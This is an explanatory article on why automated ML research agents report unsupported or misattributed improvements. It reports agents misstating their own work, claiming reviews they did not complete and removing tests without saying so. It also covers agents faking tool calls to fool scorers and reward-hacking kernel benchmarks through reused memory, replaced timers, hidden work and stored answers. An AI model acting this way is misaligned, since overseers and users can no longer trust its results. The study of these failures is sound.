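# Unsupported and Misattributed Improvement Claims by Automated Machine Learning Research Agents

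## What an agent's improvement claim says

An automated research agent is an AI system that proposes changes to machine learning code, runs experiments and reports the results with little or no human help. It typically produces an improvement claim, which is a claim that a changed system scores better than a baseline (the system it is compared with). The agent usually adds an attribution, naming the change it credits for the gain. The first agents to write whole papers appeared in 2024 and needed human-written code to start from. By 2026, anyone with a suitable graphics processor could run an agent overnight and have about a hundred finished experiments by morning.

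Outsiders who checked such reports have traced many of the gains to scoring bugs, weak baselines, lucky runs, or uncredited changes. These problems arise at different stages of an agent's work.

### The loop

The plainest example is autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives the agent a small language model to improve and divides the project into three files. `prepare.py` fetches the data and contains the scoring code, and the agent must leave it alone. `train.py` contains the model and its training procedure, and there the agent may change anything. `program.md` holds instructions in ordinary English, which a human writes and revises. An online lesson, *Karpathy's Autoresearch*, lists the steps those instructions prescribe:

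1. The agent edits `train.py` to try an idea and saves the edit in version control.
2. It runs the file, which trains the model for five minutes.
3. It reads one number from the log, the validation bits per byte. This is how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode a byte of text outside its training data, so lower is better.
4. It adds a row to a table of results. After a crash it tries a repair, or records the crash and moves on.
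5. If the number fell, the edit stays and becomes the new starting point. If not, the agent restores the last version it kept.
6. It starts again.

Each run trains for five minutes, which allows about twelve experiments an hour. The fixed time keeps runs on one machine comparable whatever the agent changes. But it also means that an edit can count as an improvement either because it helps the model learn more from each example or because it speeds up the code, so that more training fits into five minutes. Karpathy acknowledges that results from different machines are not comparable.

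Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that an agent Karpathy ran for two days made 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. The agent had not experimented on the larger model, so the changes probably would not have carried over to it if all 20 were flukes. But the larger model was trained with all 20 changes at once, so some of them may do nothing, and the 11% speedup is not evidence for any single change.

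Critics objected that this was AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that large labs have used for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker because they had no language model writing arbitrary code and learning from earlier experiments. AutoML systems tend to choose changes by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, and they output only a configuration. A language model agent forms hypotheses, so it also outputs a proposed explanation of why its configuration works.

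Autoresearch automates only the coding and the experiments, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* The AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana AI and several universities, also writes the paper. Its designers, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), explain in *The AI Scientist-v2* that they replaced the single line of edits with a tree. Each node is one experiment, with its plan, script, scores and plots. A language model writes the plan and the script, and the system runs the script. If the script fails, the system labels the node "buggy". If it runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots and marks the node buggy if a legend is missing or a chart is misleading. The system then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it; otherwise, a language model chooses the most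 promising working node based on its scores, training curves and plots.

In the search's four stages, the system builds a working prototype, tunes its hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the model does not learn), carries out the research idea, and removes parts of the method to see what each contributes. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next, and the system reruns that node with different random seeds to measure the average and spread of its results. These reruns can show that the chosen node did well by chance, but by then the search has already passed over the alternatives.

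### An invented example

Suppose an agent is improving a model that sorts photographs of leaves into ten plant species. The dataset has 10,000 labelled photographs. The model learns from 8,000 of them, the training data. The agent uses another 1,000, the validation data, to compare versions of the model while it works. The last 1,000 are test data for a final check. They are a held-out test if the agent never has access to them. The metric is accuracy, the share of photographs that the model labels correctly. The evaluation harness is the code that runs the model on the photographs and computes the accuracy.

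The baseline scores 81.0% on the validation data. The agent adds a step that sharpens edges in each photograph, and in the same edit raises the number of passes over the training data from 20 to 30. The new score is 83.0%. The agent keeps the edit and writes that edge sharpening raises accuracy by 2 points because it brings out the veins that distinguish similar species.

A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values and the order of the photographs. The agent ran the baseline with one seed. With five seeds, the same code would have scored 79.8, 80.6, 81.0, 81.7 and 82.4%. The agent also did not run an ablation, a rerun with one change removed. Suppose somebody removes the sharpening, keeps the 30 passes, and gets 82.6%. On that evidence, the sharpening accounts for 0.4 of the 2 points, less than the gap between most pairs of baseline runs.

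### Five claims in one sentence

"Edge sharpening raises accuracy by 2 points" holds only if all of the following do:

1. The reported run took place. This code, trained on these photographs, produced 83.0%.
2. The score measures the right thing, here the ability to name the species in new photographs.
3. The baseline was fair, with the same data, training time and tuning effort as its challenger.
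4. The difference exceeds noise, including the noise that comes from picking the best of many attempts.
5. Edge sharpening caused the difference.

Each claim depends on the ones above it. Without a real run there is no score, and without a difference beyond noise there is no effect to attribute to the sharpening. A reader who gives each of the five claims a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones above it hold, should give the whole sentence about a 59% chance.

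A gain can also be real while its explanation is false. Adopting the agent's whole new file may well produce a slightly better leaf classifier. But a reader who relies on the report and applies the sharpening to a bird classifier, without the longer training, will probably see almost no improvement.

### Where each claim can fail

Errors can enter the record wherever a result passes from a file into prose. There is less room for this in Autoresearch, where a text search pulls the score out of the log, than in a manuscript. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of their system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. That paper reported that a penalty intended to help a network combine familiar parts in new ways did not help. When the researchers inspected the paper, they found its description of the penalty misleading.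 A reader could think that the penalty acted on the network's hidden states (its running memory of a sequence), when it acted on the input embeddings (the vectors that stand for the symbols). One workshop reviewer, who gave the paper 7 out of 10, made this mistake when describing the penalty.

The same paper's training and test sets overlapped by about 57%, so its test scores may partly have reflected memorization. This problem came from the data and required no tampering with the scoring code. That is a reason to doubt the argument in *Karpathy's Autoresearch* that an agent cannot game the metric because it cannot modify the scoring file. Even with that file locked, an agent that makes a hundred attempts a night against the same validation text can still overfit to that text.

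A baseline can be unfair before the agent edits anything. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 long research tasks, each with a starting program that worked but was deliberately mediocre. Beating such a program proves little, so the scoring also used an expert's solution as a reference point. Readers of ordinary agent reports rarely have one, so they have to judge how good the starting point was. The AI Scientist-v2 tunes its prototype before trying the research idea, which is a sensible guard against a weak baseline. But it then refines the idea further, and if the baseline gets no further refinement, the comparison again favors the idea. In the leaf example, the ten extra passes make the comparison unfair and also make it unclear whether the claimed change caused the improvement.

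Noise affects which edits an agent keeps. Autoresearch compares one run with one earlier run and keeps whichever scores lower, however small the difference. In a Hacker News discussion, a commenter noticed that the last "kept improvement" in Karpathy's plot was titled "random seed 42 -> 137". That edit changed only the random seed, and the loop had no way to distinguish it from an edit based on an idea. Prime Intellect, which runs a benchmark where agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, warns that improvements there are hard to distinguish from seed noise.

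The agents' results also vary from one attempt to the next. Li and colleagues ran every model three times on each task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest model led the weakest by 0.237 when scores were averaged across runs, but by only 0.122 when only the best of the three runs was counted. Someone who saw only the best runs would think the models were much closer in performance than they are.

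Nothing in the autoresearch cycle tests the cause an agent gives for an improvement. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* shows the same plot, with 83 experiments, 15 of them kept, and labels that include reasons such as "more cooldown helps" (cooldown is the lowering of the learning rate towards the end of training). Bits per byte determine whether an edit is kept, so the agent would have kept the same edit if it had written down the opposite reason.

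The AI Scientist-v2 has a stage for ablations, which is an advance on this point, but the stage ends when its computing budget runs out, even if some credited components haven't been tested. Claims to have found a new method deserve particular suspicion. Li and colleagues took the best run of each model on each task, which gave them 252 solutions. Their review, which used AI judges, counted three as novel. The strongest solutions mainly adapted or combined established techniques.

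Human researchers were crediting improvements to the wrong change long before agents began doing so at a hundred experiments a night. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, criticized papers that propose many tweaks without proper ablations, so that nobody can tell which one mattered. Their main example is a study by Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of gains credited to new network architectures came from better hyperparameter tuning. With equal tuning, a network design hardly modified since 1997 performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt also objected to speculation presented as explanation, and admitted to having written some themselves. They considered ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. Matters have not clearly improved since. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, used language models to annotate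 40 technical reports on openly available language models and found 73 claims of a new architecture or training method. Of these, 19 came with a controlled comparison, 20 with a comparison that changed other things too, and 34 with no comparison.

### How long a finding lasts

Most evidence about agents comes from models that newer ones have since replaced. To estimate how much this matters, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the set-ups of 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each effect. By September 2026, 44% of the findings had expired, meaning a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Another 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. In 2023, for example, 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake, but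 recent models given the same prompts rarely invent one.

The 50 findings range from flattery of users to cultural bias, so the 44% is not an estimate for research agents, and the pattern behind it is more useful. Most of the findings that expired were about capability failures, such as miscounting letters or losing facts in long documents, while findings about preferences and judgement lasted better. The tendency of AI judges to favour their own output even grew.

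A fabrication rate or bug rate therefore applies to the model that produced it and needs to be reported with that model's name and date. Findings about faults in the procedure should stay relevant for longer, because a loop that keeps any edit with a lower score in a single run will keep edits that scored lower by chance, however good the model that writes them.

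## Comparing the report with the code, logs and results

Of the five claims in an agent's sentence, the easiest to check is that the reported run took place and produced the reported score. A reader can check this without judging whether the idea is good. Checking takes time and requires the run's artifacts, which are the code, logs, configurations and result files it leaves behind.

In the leaf example, the reader would look for the 83.0% in the result files and check that it is validation accuracy from the run with edge sharpening, not, say, training accuracy from an earlier run. Then they would check that the code that produced the 83.0% contains the sharpening step the agent described and calls it. Finally, they would look for a log of every experiment in the agent's plan. If the agent planned five seeds and only three logs exist, either two runs never happened or nobody saved their output.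 The reader cannot tell which, so any claim the agent made about those two runs is unverifiable, meaning that the surviving artifacts neither confirm nor contradict it.

The version of the code matters because agents keep editing after a test has passed. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

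This checking can be a routine part of review. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated system that wrote 166 papers, includes a review standard under which reviewers check each manuscript against its code, experiment logs and raw output. One of the eight failure modes in the standard covers references that do not exist and real papers cited for claims they do not make.

### 117 papers, with and without their files

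In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published ResearchArena, a test of how good agents' computer science papers are when someone also inspects the files behind them. They used three coding agents: Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running K2.5. Each agent received short guidelines and a field, such as compiler optimization or computer vision. It then had to find an idea, plan and run the experiments, and write and revise the paper. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields and so produced 39 papers, for a total of 117.

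The papers went through three reviews. First, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system, read only the manuscript and scored it on the ICLR conference's 0–10 scale. Then all three agents reviewed every paper, including their own, with read-only access to the files. They checked numbers against results and looked up references online. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files by hand. The percentages below come from that inspection.

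| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradict their artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fake references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with a mismatch between plan and execution | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
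| Experiments planned per attempt | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

Judged on the manuscript alone, Claude Code scored 5.45, between the reviewer's averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human submissions to ICLR 2025. But those averages differ by only 0.25 points, whereas the human reviewers' averages for the same submissions differ by 1.52. Because the reviewer barely separates accepted papers from rejected ones, its scores can't establish that an agent's paper is competitive.

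Scores fell for all three agents when the reviewers had the files, but some of the drop may have come from using different reviewers with different instructions. The manual inspection is better evidence, and Zhang and colleagues concluded from it that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

The rates of 5%, 31% and 77% count papers with a results mismatch, a settings mismatch, or both. In a results mismatch, a number in the paper differs from the result files, logs or other outputs. In a settings mismatch, the paper describes a component that the code lacks, or gives a hyperparameter that differs from the configuration file. Zhang and colleagues call both "fabricated results", which is harsher than the definition warrants, because a paper with one wrong learning rate counts the same as a paper with an invented results table. Some cases were plainly invention.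 Kimi Code made up experimental results and reported baselines that it had never run, and Claude Code occasionally fabricated results after an experiment failed. The rate for fake references is similarly broad, since it includes citations with incorrect bibliographic details.

A mismatch between plan and execution means that the agent's files differ from its experimental plan or from the resulting manuscript. Typical cases are a baseline that is in the plan but not in the code, and an ablation that the agent specified but never ran. Codex had by far the fewest contradictions between paper and artifacts, but it did slightly worse than Claude Code on this measure. Kimi Code did worst. It planned the most experiments and spent the least time on its papers, about 4 hours each compared with 13 for Claude Code, which may explain why it left out much of what it had planned.

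"Underpowered" describes experiments that use a single small dataset, one model size or one seed when the question calls for more. Such a paper can still be honest, and many of Codex's were, since Codex often labeled them pilot or feasibility studies. When Zhang and colleagues gave Codex faster processors for the eight fields that need them, its average score with the files fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

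With 39 papers per agent, small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between Codex, with 2 contradictory papers, and Kimi Code, with 30, is too large to dismiss.

### Follow-up papers for national laboratory scientists

Older estimates were as bad as the one for Kimi Code. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that fabricated or invalidated results were found in roughly 80% of coding-agent tasks on MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 201 open-ended machine learning tasks taken from conference workshops. That figure combines results that never existed with results that existed but were invalid, and it describes 2025 models.

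*Into the Unknown*, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released in October 2026, tests much newer agents. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, supplied 15 of their papers. For each paper, they proposed an unpublished follow-up and specified what a successful one would have to contain. The papers cover quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning, with one each from computational imaging and color science. Nine agents each wrote a follow-up to every paper, making 135 submissions. The agents had no time limit and received the rules in advance, including the requirement that every number in a submitted paper trace to an entry in the logs.

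An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked each submission four times against a list of integrity criteria. It failed 114 of the 135 submissions. The 21 that passed came from only three agents: GPT-6 Astra with 11, GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4. No submission met all of the scientists' conditions.

In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done. Only two submissions presented numbers typed directly into the code as if an experiment had computed them. A submission could have more than one of these faults.

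*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines the judge's verdicts on individual criteria. The judge checked each submission against about 18 criteria, and a single failure was enough to fail the whole paper. Of the 2,376 verdicts, 469 were failures, or about one in five. Typical failures included descriptions that resembled what the agent did but were inaccurate. One paper reported 400 passes over the training data where the logs contained 320, another reported ten seeds where the agent had run nine, and a third described a term in the agent's model that the final simulation never applied.

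A more lenient rule would change the total only a little. If a submission could pass by meeting 90% of its integrity criteria, 31 of the 135 would pass, all from the same three agents. The choice of judge also affects the result. GPT-6 Astra passed 6 submissions in a sample of 30, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 when Alfaqeeh and colleagues used it to regrade the same sample. The figure of 114 therefore partly reflects a strict rule and a strict judge, but the large differences between agents look more reliable.

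Only three of the 15 papers are in machine learning, so the failure rate may not apply to an agent improving a classifier. The tasks are also harder than those behind most improvement claims, because about half have no single score for the agent to raise.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that contradicts the record may be misattributed rather than invented. To measure how often numbers are invented, Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched the agents' files for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right source and found 47 in the files as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. The other 6 had no source in the files.

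The sample contained a higher share of easily traceable numbers than a typical paper would. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers are genuine numbers in the wrong place. The other 19% are not necessarily fabricated, because an agent can compute a value and fail to save it.

One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that value belonged to the baseline. Another reported an error of 0.045 for its new model, but the matching entry was the standard deviation of a different run. In a third paper, a cost multiplier of 1.57 matched only a log line recording how many seconds a step had taken. Swapping the baseline and the method is the worst of these errors for someone reading an improvement claim, because the claim is a comparison of the two.

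A simple automatic check that approves any number found anywhere in the files would have approved between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. This is because agents produce thousands of values, so most short decimals match at least one of them.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that also looks at the surrounding words. It works like this:

1. It extracts each number from the paper, together with the nearby text or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
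2. It finds every entry in the machine-written result files that rounds to the same value. It ignores the agent's notes and code, since a number in an agent's prose is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It scores how well each entry fits. The score is the number of words that the claim and the entry share, divided by the square root of a product: the number of words in the claim times the number of distinct words in the two together. Entries with long, generic descriptions therefore score low.
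4. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. For 0.4583 they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
5. It certifies the number only if the best score reaches 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

In one paper, an agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in an output file under the name `half_chain_entropy_bits`, gave the match a score of 0.38, and certified the number. Another agent reported 0.1000 for an encoder. That value occurred 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. The human labelers agreed with both decisions.

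Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, people had traced 78 to the right source. It achieves this accuracy by certifying only about 23% of the results in a typical paper. People could trace an estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in the other, so it would usually be wrong to treat an uncertified number as false. It is more sensible to accept the certified numbers and have a person check the rest. A certified number can still come from a faulty experiment, because the check establishes only where the number came from.

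### Experiments that never ran

Missing work is harder to spot than a wrong number because the report contains nothing to look up. The reader has to start with the original plan.

Lee and colleagues describe a case where an agent, Claude Fable 5, missed unrun experiments while checking its own work. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included each family at only one setting, so four planned experiments never started. The agent then wrote a second script to confirm that everything had finished, but built it from the launch script's list instead of the plan. The second script reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

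The researchers read the full working records of 64 submissions and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58. In 21, the agent reduced the assigned work without permission by running fewer experiments or substituting an easier comparison. In 34, it recognized that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. An agent that openly documents a shortfall has failed at the task, but its report may be accurate.

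Outsiders often can't do this check. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the judge found required files or records missing or inadequate. The tasks required, for example, a dated plan written before the evaluation and a separate training log for each seed.

### Why agents write such reports

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, observed reports diverging from the work they described as it happened. They made four attempts to turn a machine learning idea into a paper, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan and evaluate and Claude Code to write the code and the text. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on why one method of detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules fails. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it.

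All three failed attempts showed what Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift. When an agent met a technical obstacle, it simplified the method until something ran. One attempt was meant to combine two published techniques for planning inside a learned model of an environment. Training hit a time limit with 1% of the steps complete. The agent treated the slowness as an error and rewrote the training script around a simpler, more familiar method. The new script ran, but it no longer tested the original idea. If an agent then writes its methods section from the plan, the paper will describe an experiment the agent didn't run.

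The agents also failed to keep to their earlier decisions as a project grew. The coding agent set new hyperparameters instead of looking up the ones in the plan, and it called functions in ways that didn't match its own definitions. At the writing stage, it relied on recent files and did not consult the original idea and hypotheses. Trehan and Chopra responded by adding a shared configuration file and a written log after each session, and by having the agent write and test code before running the experiment. They report that these measures helped, but that the agents still sometimes failed to follow the instructions and the growing number of logs caused problems too.

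A third pattern, which they call overexcitement, appears in how agents report their results. One agent announced that it had validated its hypothesis and matched the baseline, but its experiment used a placeholder for the reward signal, and the baseline scored less than a tenth of its published level.

These observations from four projects with 2025 models show how false reports can arise, but not how often each cause is at work. The data from *Into the Unknown* allow a rough test of the memory explanation. If agents misreport because they lose track during long projects, longer runs should yield less accurate papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no such relationship after accounting for which agent did the work and which task it had. Submissions that failed the integrity check did take longer, with a median of 9.2 hours against 2.3 for those that passed. However, the slower agents write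 less accurate papers, and a given agent does no worse on its longer runs. Hours are a crude measure of how much an agent has to remember, so forgetting may still explain particular errors. It probably doesn't explain why some agents are so much less accurate than others.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied a simpler task, with much less to keep track of. Their test, OverclaimBench, asks an agent to review a collection of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and write a one-page brief, including how it scoped the review. Every collection fits in the context window of each of the main models. The researchers then compare the agent's final report with the transcript, which records every file the agent opened.

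A file counts as opened if the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents that it can start and assign work to) was shown at least one line found nowhere else in the collection. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs with 12 models. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. In another 27% it didn't mention the gap, and in only 20% did it admit the gap. Misleading reports, meaning those that made the false claim or didn't mention the gap, made up between 59% (Claude Opus 5) and 96% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of each model's incomplete reviews.

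The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to use subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%.

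OverclaimBench's percentages are poor predictions for other work, because it involves no machine learning research and its designers chose large collections after smaller ones did not reliably produce the behavior. Severe cases seem much rarer in ordinary use. Selena Zhang of the research group Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) and found severe overselling of success in around 2%. This is compatible with OverclaimBench's figure, which counts any undisclosed gap, severe or not, and only among reviews that were incomplete.

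Smyth and colleagues suspect that training causes the false claims. If the people or programs that grade a model during training see mainly its final answer, a confident claim of completion can score as high as real completion, and an honest admission that the work is incomplete may score lower. Another possibility is that training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported. Training would then not have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on tedious tasks. The study tested neither explanation. OpenAI provides some support for the first, having attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. This remedy was at best partial, since the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete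 review in 48% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench.

### Error and intent

A mismatch between the report and the code, logs or results proves that the report is wrong, but it is weak evidence about whether the agent was trying to mislead anyone. To avoid having to judge intent, Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming as reporting something that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts, whatever the reason.

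Many of the known cases look like ordinary mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. It had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project, so the request it was supposed to update remained unchanged. The agent had nothing obvious to gain from this. Swapping a standard deviation for a mean looks like a similar mistake.

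Agents also sometimes describe what they expect to find. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof, some of its reports restated the flawed step in its correct textbook form and then certified the proof. The researchers suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one in the file. Something similar could happen when an agent describes its own method, particularly if the method began as a standard one.

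But simple carelessness should produce errors in both directions, and most of the errors overstate success. In *AgentSWE*, the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but the result fits with the other studies and suggests a bias towards reporting success. Training that favored confident summaries could produce this bias in a model that had no aim of deceiving anyone. It would be useful to know whether misattributed numbers also favor the new method over the baseline more often than chance would predict.

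Evidence about what an agent knew has to come from its reasoning. In one of the Transluce sessions, an agent was converting a set of software tests. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user in its report that the integration tests were converted, with a check mark. It hadn't forgotten the deletion, since it had mentioned it immediately before writing the report. It may have been hiding the deletion, or it may have thought it too minor to include, as it also noted that most of the core functionality was intact. In other sessions, agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then did so without telling the user, which is harder to excuse.

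The clearest sign so far of intent to deceive comes from a security incident in 2026. OpenAI agents meant to run in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which the evaluation group METR found that some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Comparing an agent's report with its logs would not reliably catch faked calls, because the agent may have falsified both.

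## Finding bugs and shortcuts in the measurement

A score can match the logs and still be wrong if the evaluation harness that computed it had a bug. Suppose that in the leaf example, the agent's edit makes the program crash on 40 of the 1,000 validation photographs, mostly blurred ones, and the harness leaves those 40 out of the count. The old version labeled 810 of 1,000 photographs correctly (81.0%), and the new version labels 795 of the remaining 960 correctly (82.8%). Reported accuracy rises by almost 2 points, even though the new version labels 15 fewer photographs correctly.

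An agent doesn't have to look for such a bug to benefit from it. If it tries hundreds of edits and keeps whichever score best, it will tend to keep edits that set off bugs, since these often raise the score more than real improvements do. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that does not serve the purpose of the task. The term covers accidents as well as deliberate tricks. (Rerunning the same code until it gets a lucky score is also worthless, but that exploits noise and not a fault in the harness.)

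The best-documented cases involve code for graphics processors (GPUs). The score is usually the code's running time, so false gains can be enormous, and anyone with the same hardware can rerun the code.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist-v2, announced a system that writes CUDA kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out an operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices, and CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for writing them. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system starts from an operation in PyTorch, a machine learning library. Language models translate the operation into a kernel and then propose faster versions, working from up to five earlier kernels sorted from slowest to fastest. The harness accepts a kernel as correct if its output is close enough to PyTorch's. The speedup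 is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's.

The tasks came from KernelBench, a public set of 250 operations. Lange and colleagues reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of them, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those 186 and 1.34 times on all 250. These medians are modest, but the announcement emphasized the extremes. The project page listed speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. The company advertised kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch for common operations.

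Outside users started rerunning the kernels almost immediately. One found that a kernel with a claimed 150x speedup, probably the triangular one, was 3 times slower than PyTorch. TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025) covered this result. The timings were also suspect because Sakana had run its benchmark twice with "wildly different results", as the AI researcher Lucas Beyer pointed out in the same article.

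The correctness check should have rejected kernels that didn't do the work. It could fail because of how GPU memory works:

1. The harness runs PyTorch's version, which leaves the correct answer in a block of memory.
2. PyTorch marks the block as free but doesn't erase it.
3. The new kernel requests space for its own output and gets the same block, with the old answer still in it.
4. The kernel writes nothing, or only part of the answer.
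5. The harness reads the block, finds the correct answer there and passes the kernel.

Six days before Sakana's announcement, the evaluation group METR published *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which describes a similar failure in a KernelBench result that was far too fast. METR removed the result and believed that the solution had picked up the reference answer from reused memory. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that Sakana had also thrown out some early results because its system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. Sakana therefore knew about this kind of failure but had removed only the cases it found.

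Within days, Sakana conceded that its system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases". It added that the system could exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks, apologized, and promised to revise the paper. According to Techmeme's summary, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha then told Nikkei Asia that his preliminary estimate was that the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which means kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast as PyTorch rather than the advertised 10 to 100 times.

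### The corrected benchmark

The revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. It also reported an average speedup of 3.13 for a newer version of the system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49 when the researchers excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

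This was a new experiment with newer language models, not a recount of the February results. The new figures are averages, while the old 1.52 was a median over successes, so it is a coincidence that 1.49 is so close to it.

Lange and colleagues excluded 88 of the 200 tasks. In some, the correct outputs were so close to zero that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer. In others, the outputs barely changed when the inputs did. One task applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, to a single number, so the answer was always 1. A kernel that just output 1 ran 124 times faster than PyTorch.

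Most of the 88 tasks, however, were on the list because a language model had judged the PyTorch reference code wasteful. In one, the reference performs a full matrix multiplication by a diagonal matrix, when scaling each row by one number would be enough. A kernel that does the scaling gets the right answer and runs 51 times faster, but Lange and colleagues count this as a fake speedup. The designers of another system, CUDA-L1, present a 64-fold speedup on the same task as one of its discoveries. The kernel really is much faster than the reference code, but that is no evidence that the system can outdo a competent programmer. The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore comes partly from defective tests and partly from weak baselines.

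### Other systems, same shortcuts

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write kernels by rewarding it for speed. In their first attempt, 82 of the 250 resulting programs (32.8%) exploited a flaw in how KernelBench measures time, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. Changing the prompt was not enough to stop the exploit, so they had to repair the timing code.

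After the repairs, CUDA-L1 had an average speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. The average still includes the diagonal matrix task and others that Lange and colleagues excluded from their own results, so it is probably inflated too.

The largest count of reward hacking comes from NVIDIA, where Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) built *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark of 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models, and had agents compete to solve them. Their harness, together with a language model that read the code, rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking.

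| Shortcut | What the code does | Submissions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Computes with less precise numbers than the problem specifies, then converts the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timer | Replaces the functions that measure running time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hidden work | Moves work to a queue that the timer doesn't cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saved output | Stores the answer during the correctness check and returns it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
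| Other | Mainly other ways of hiding or skipping work | 29 | 0.7% |

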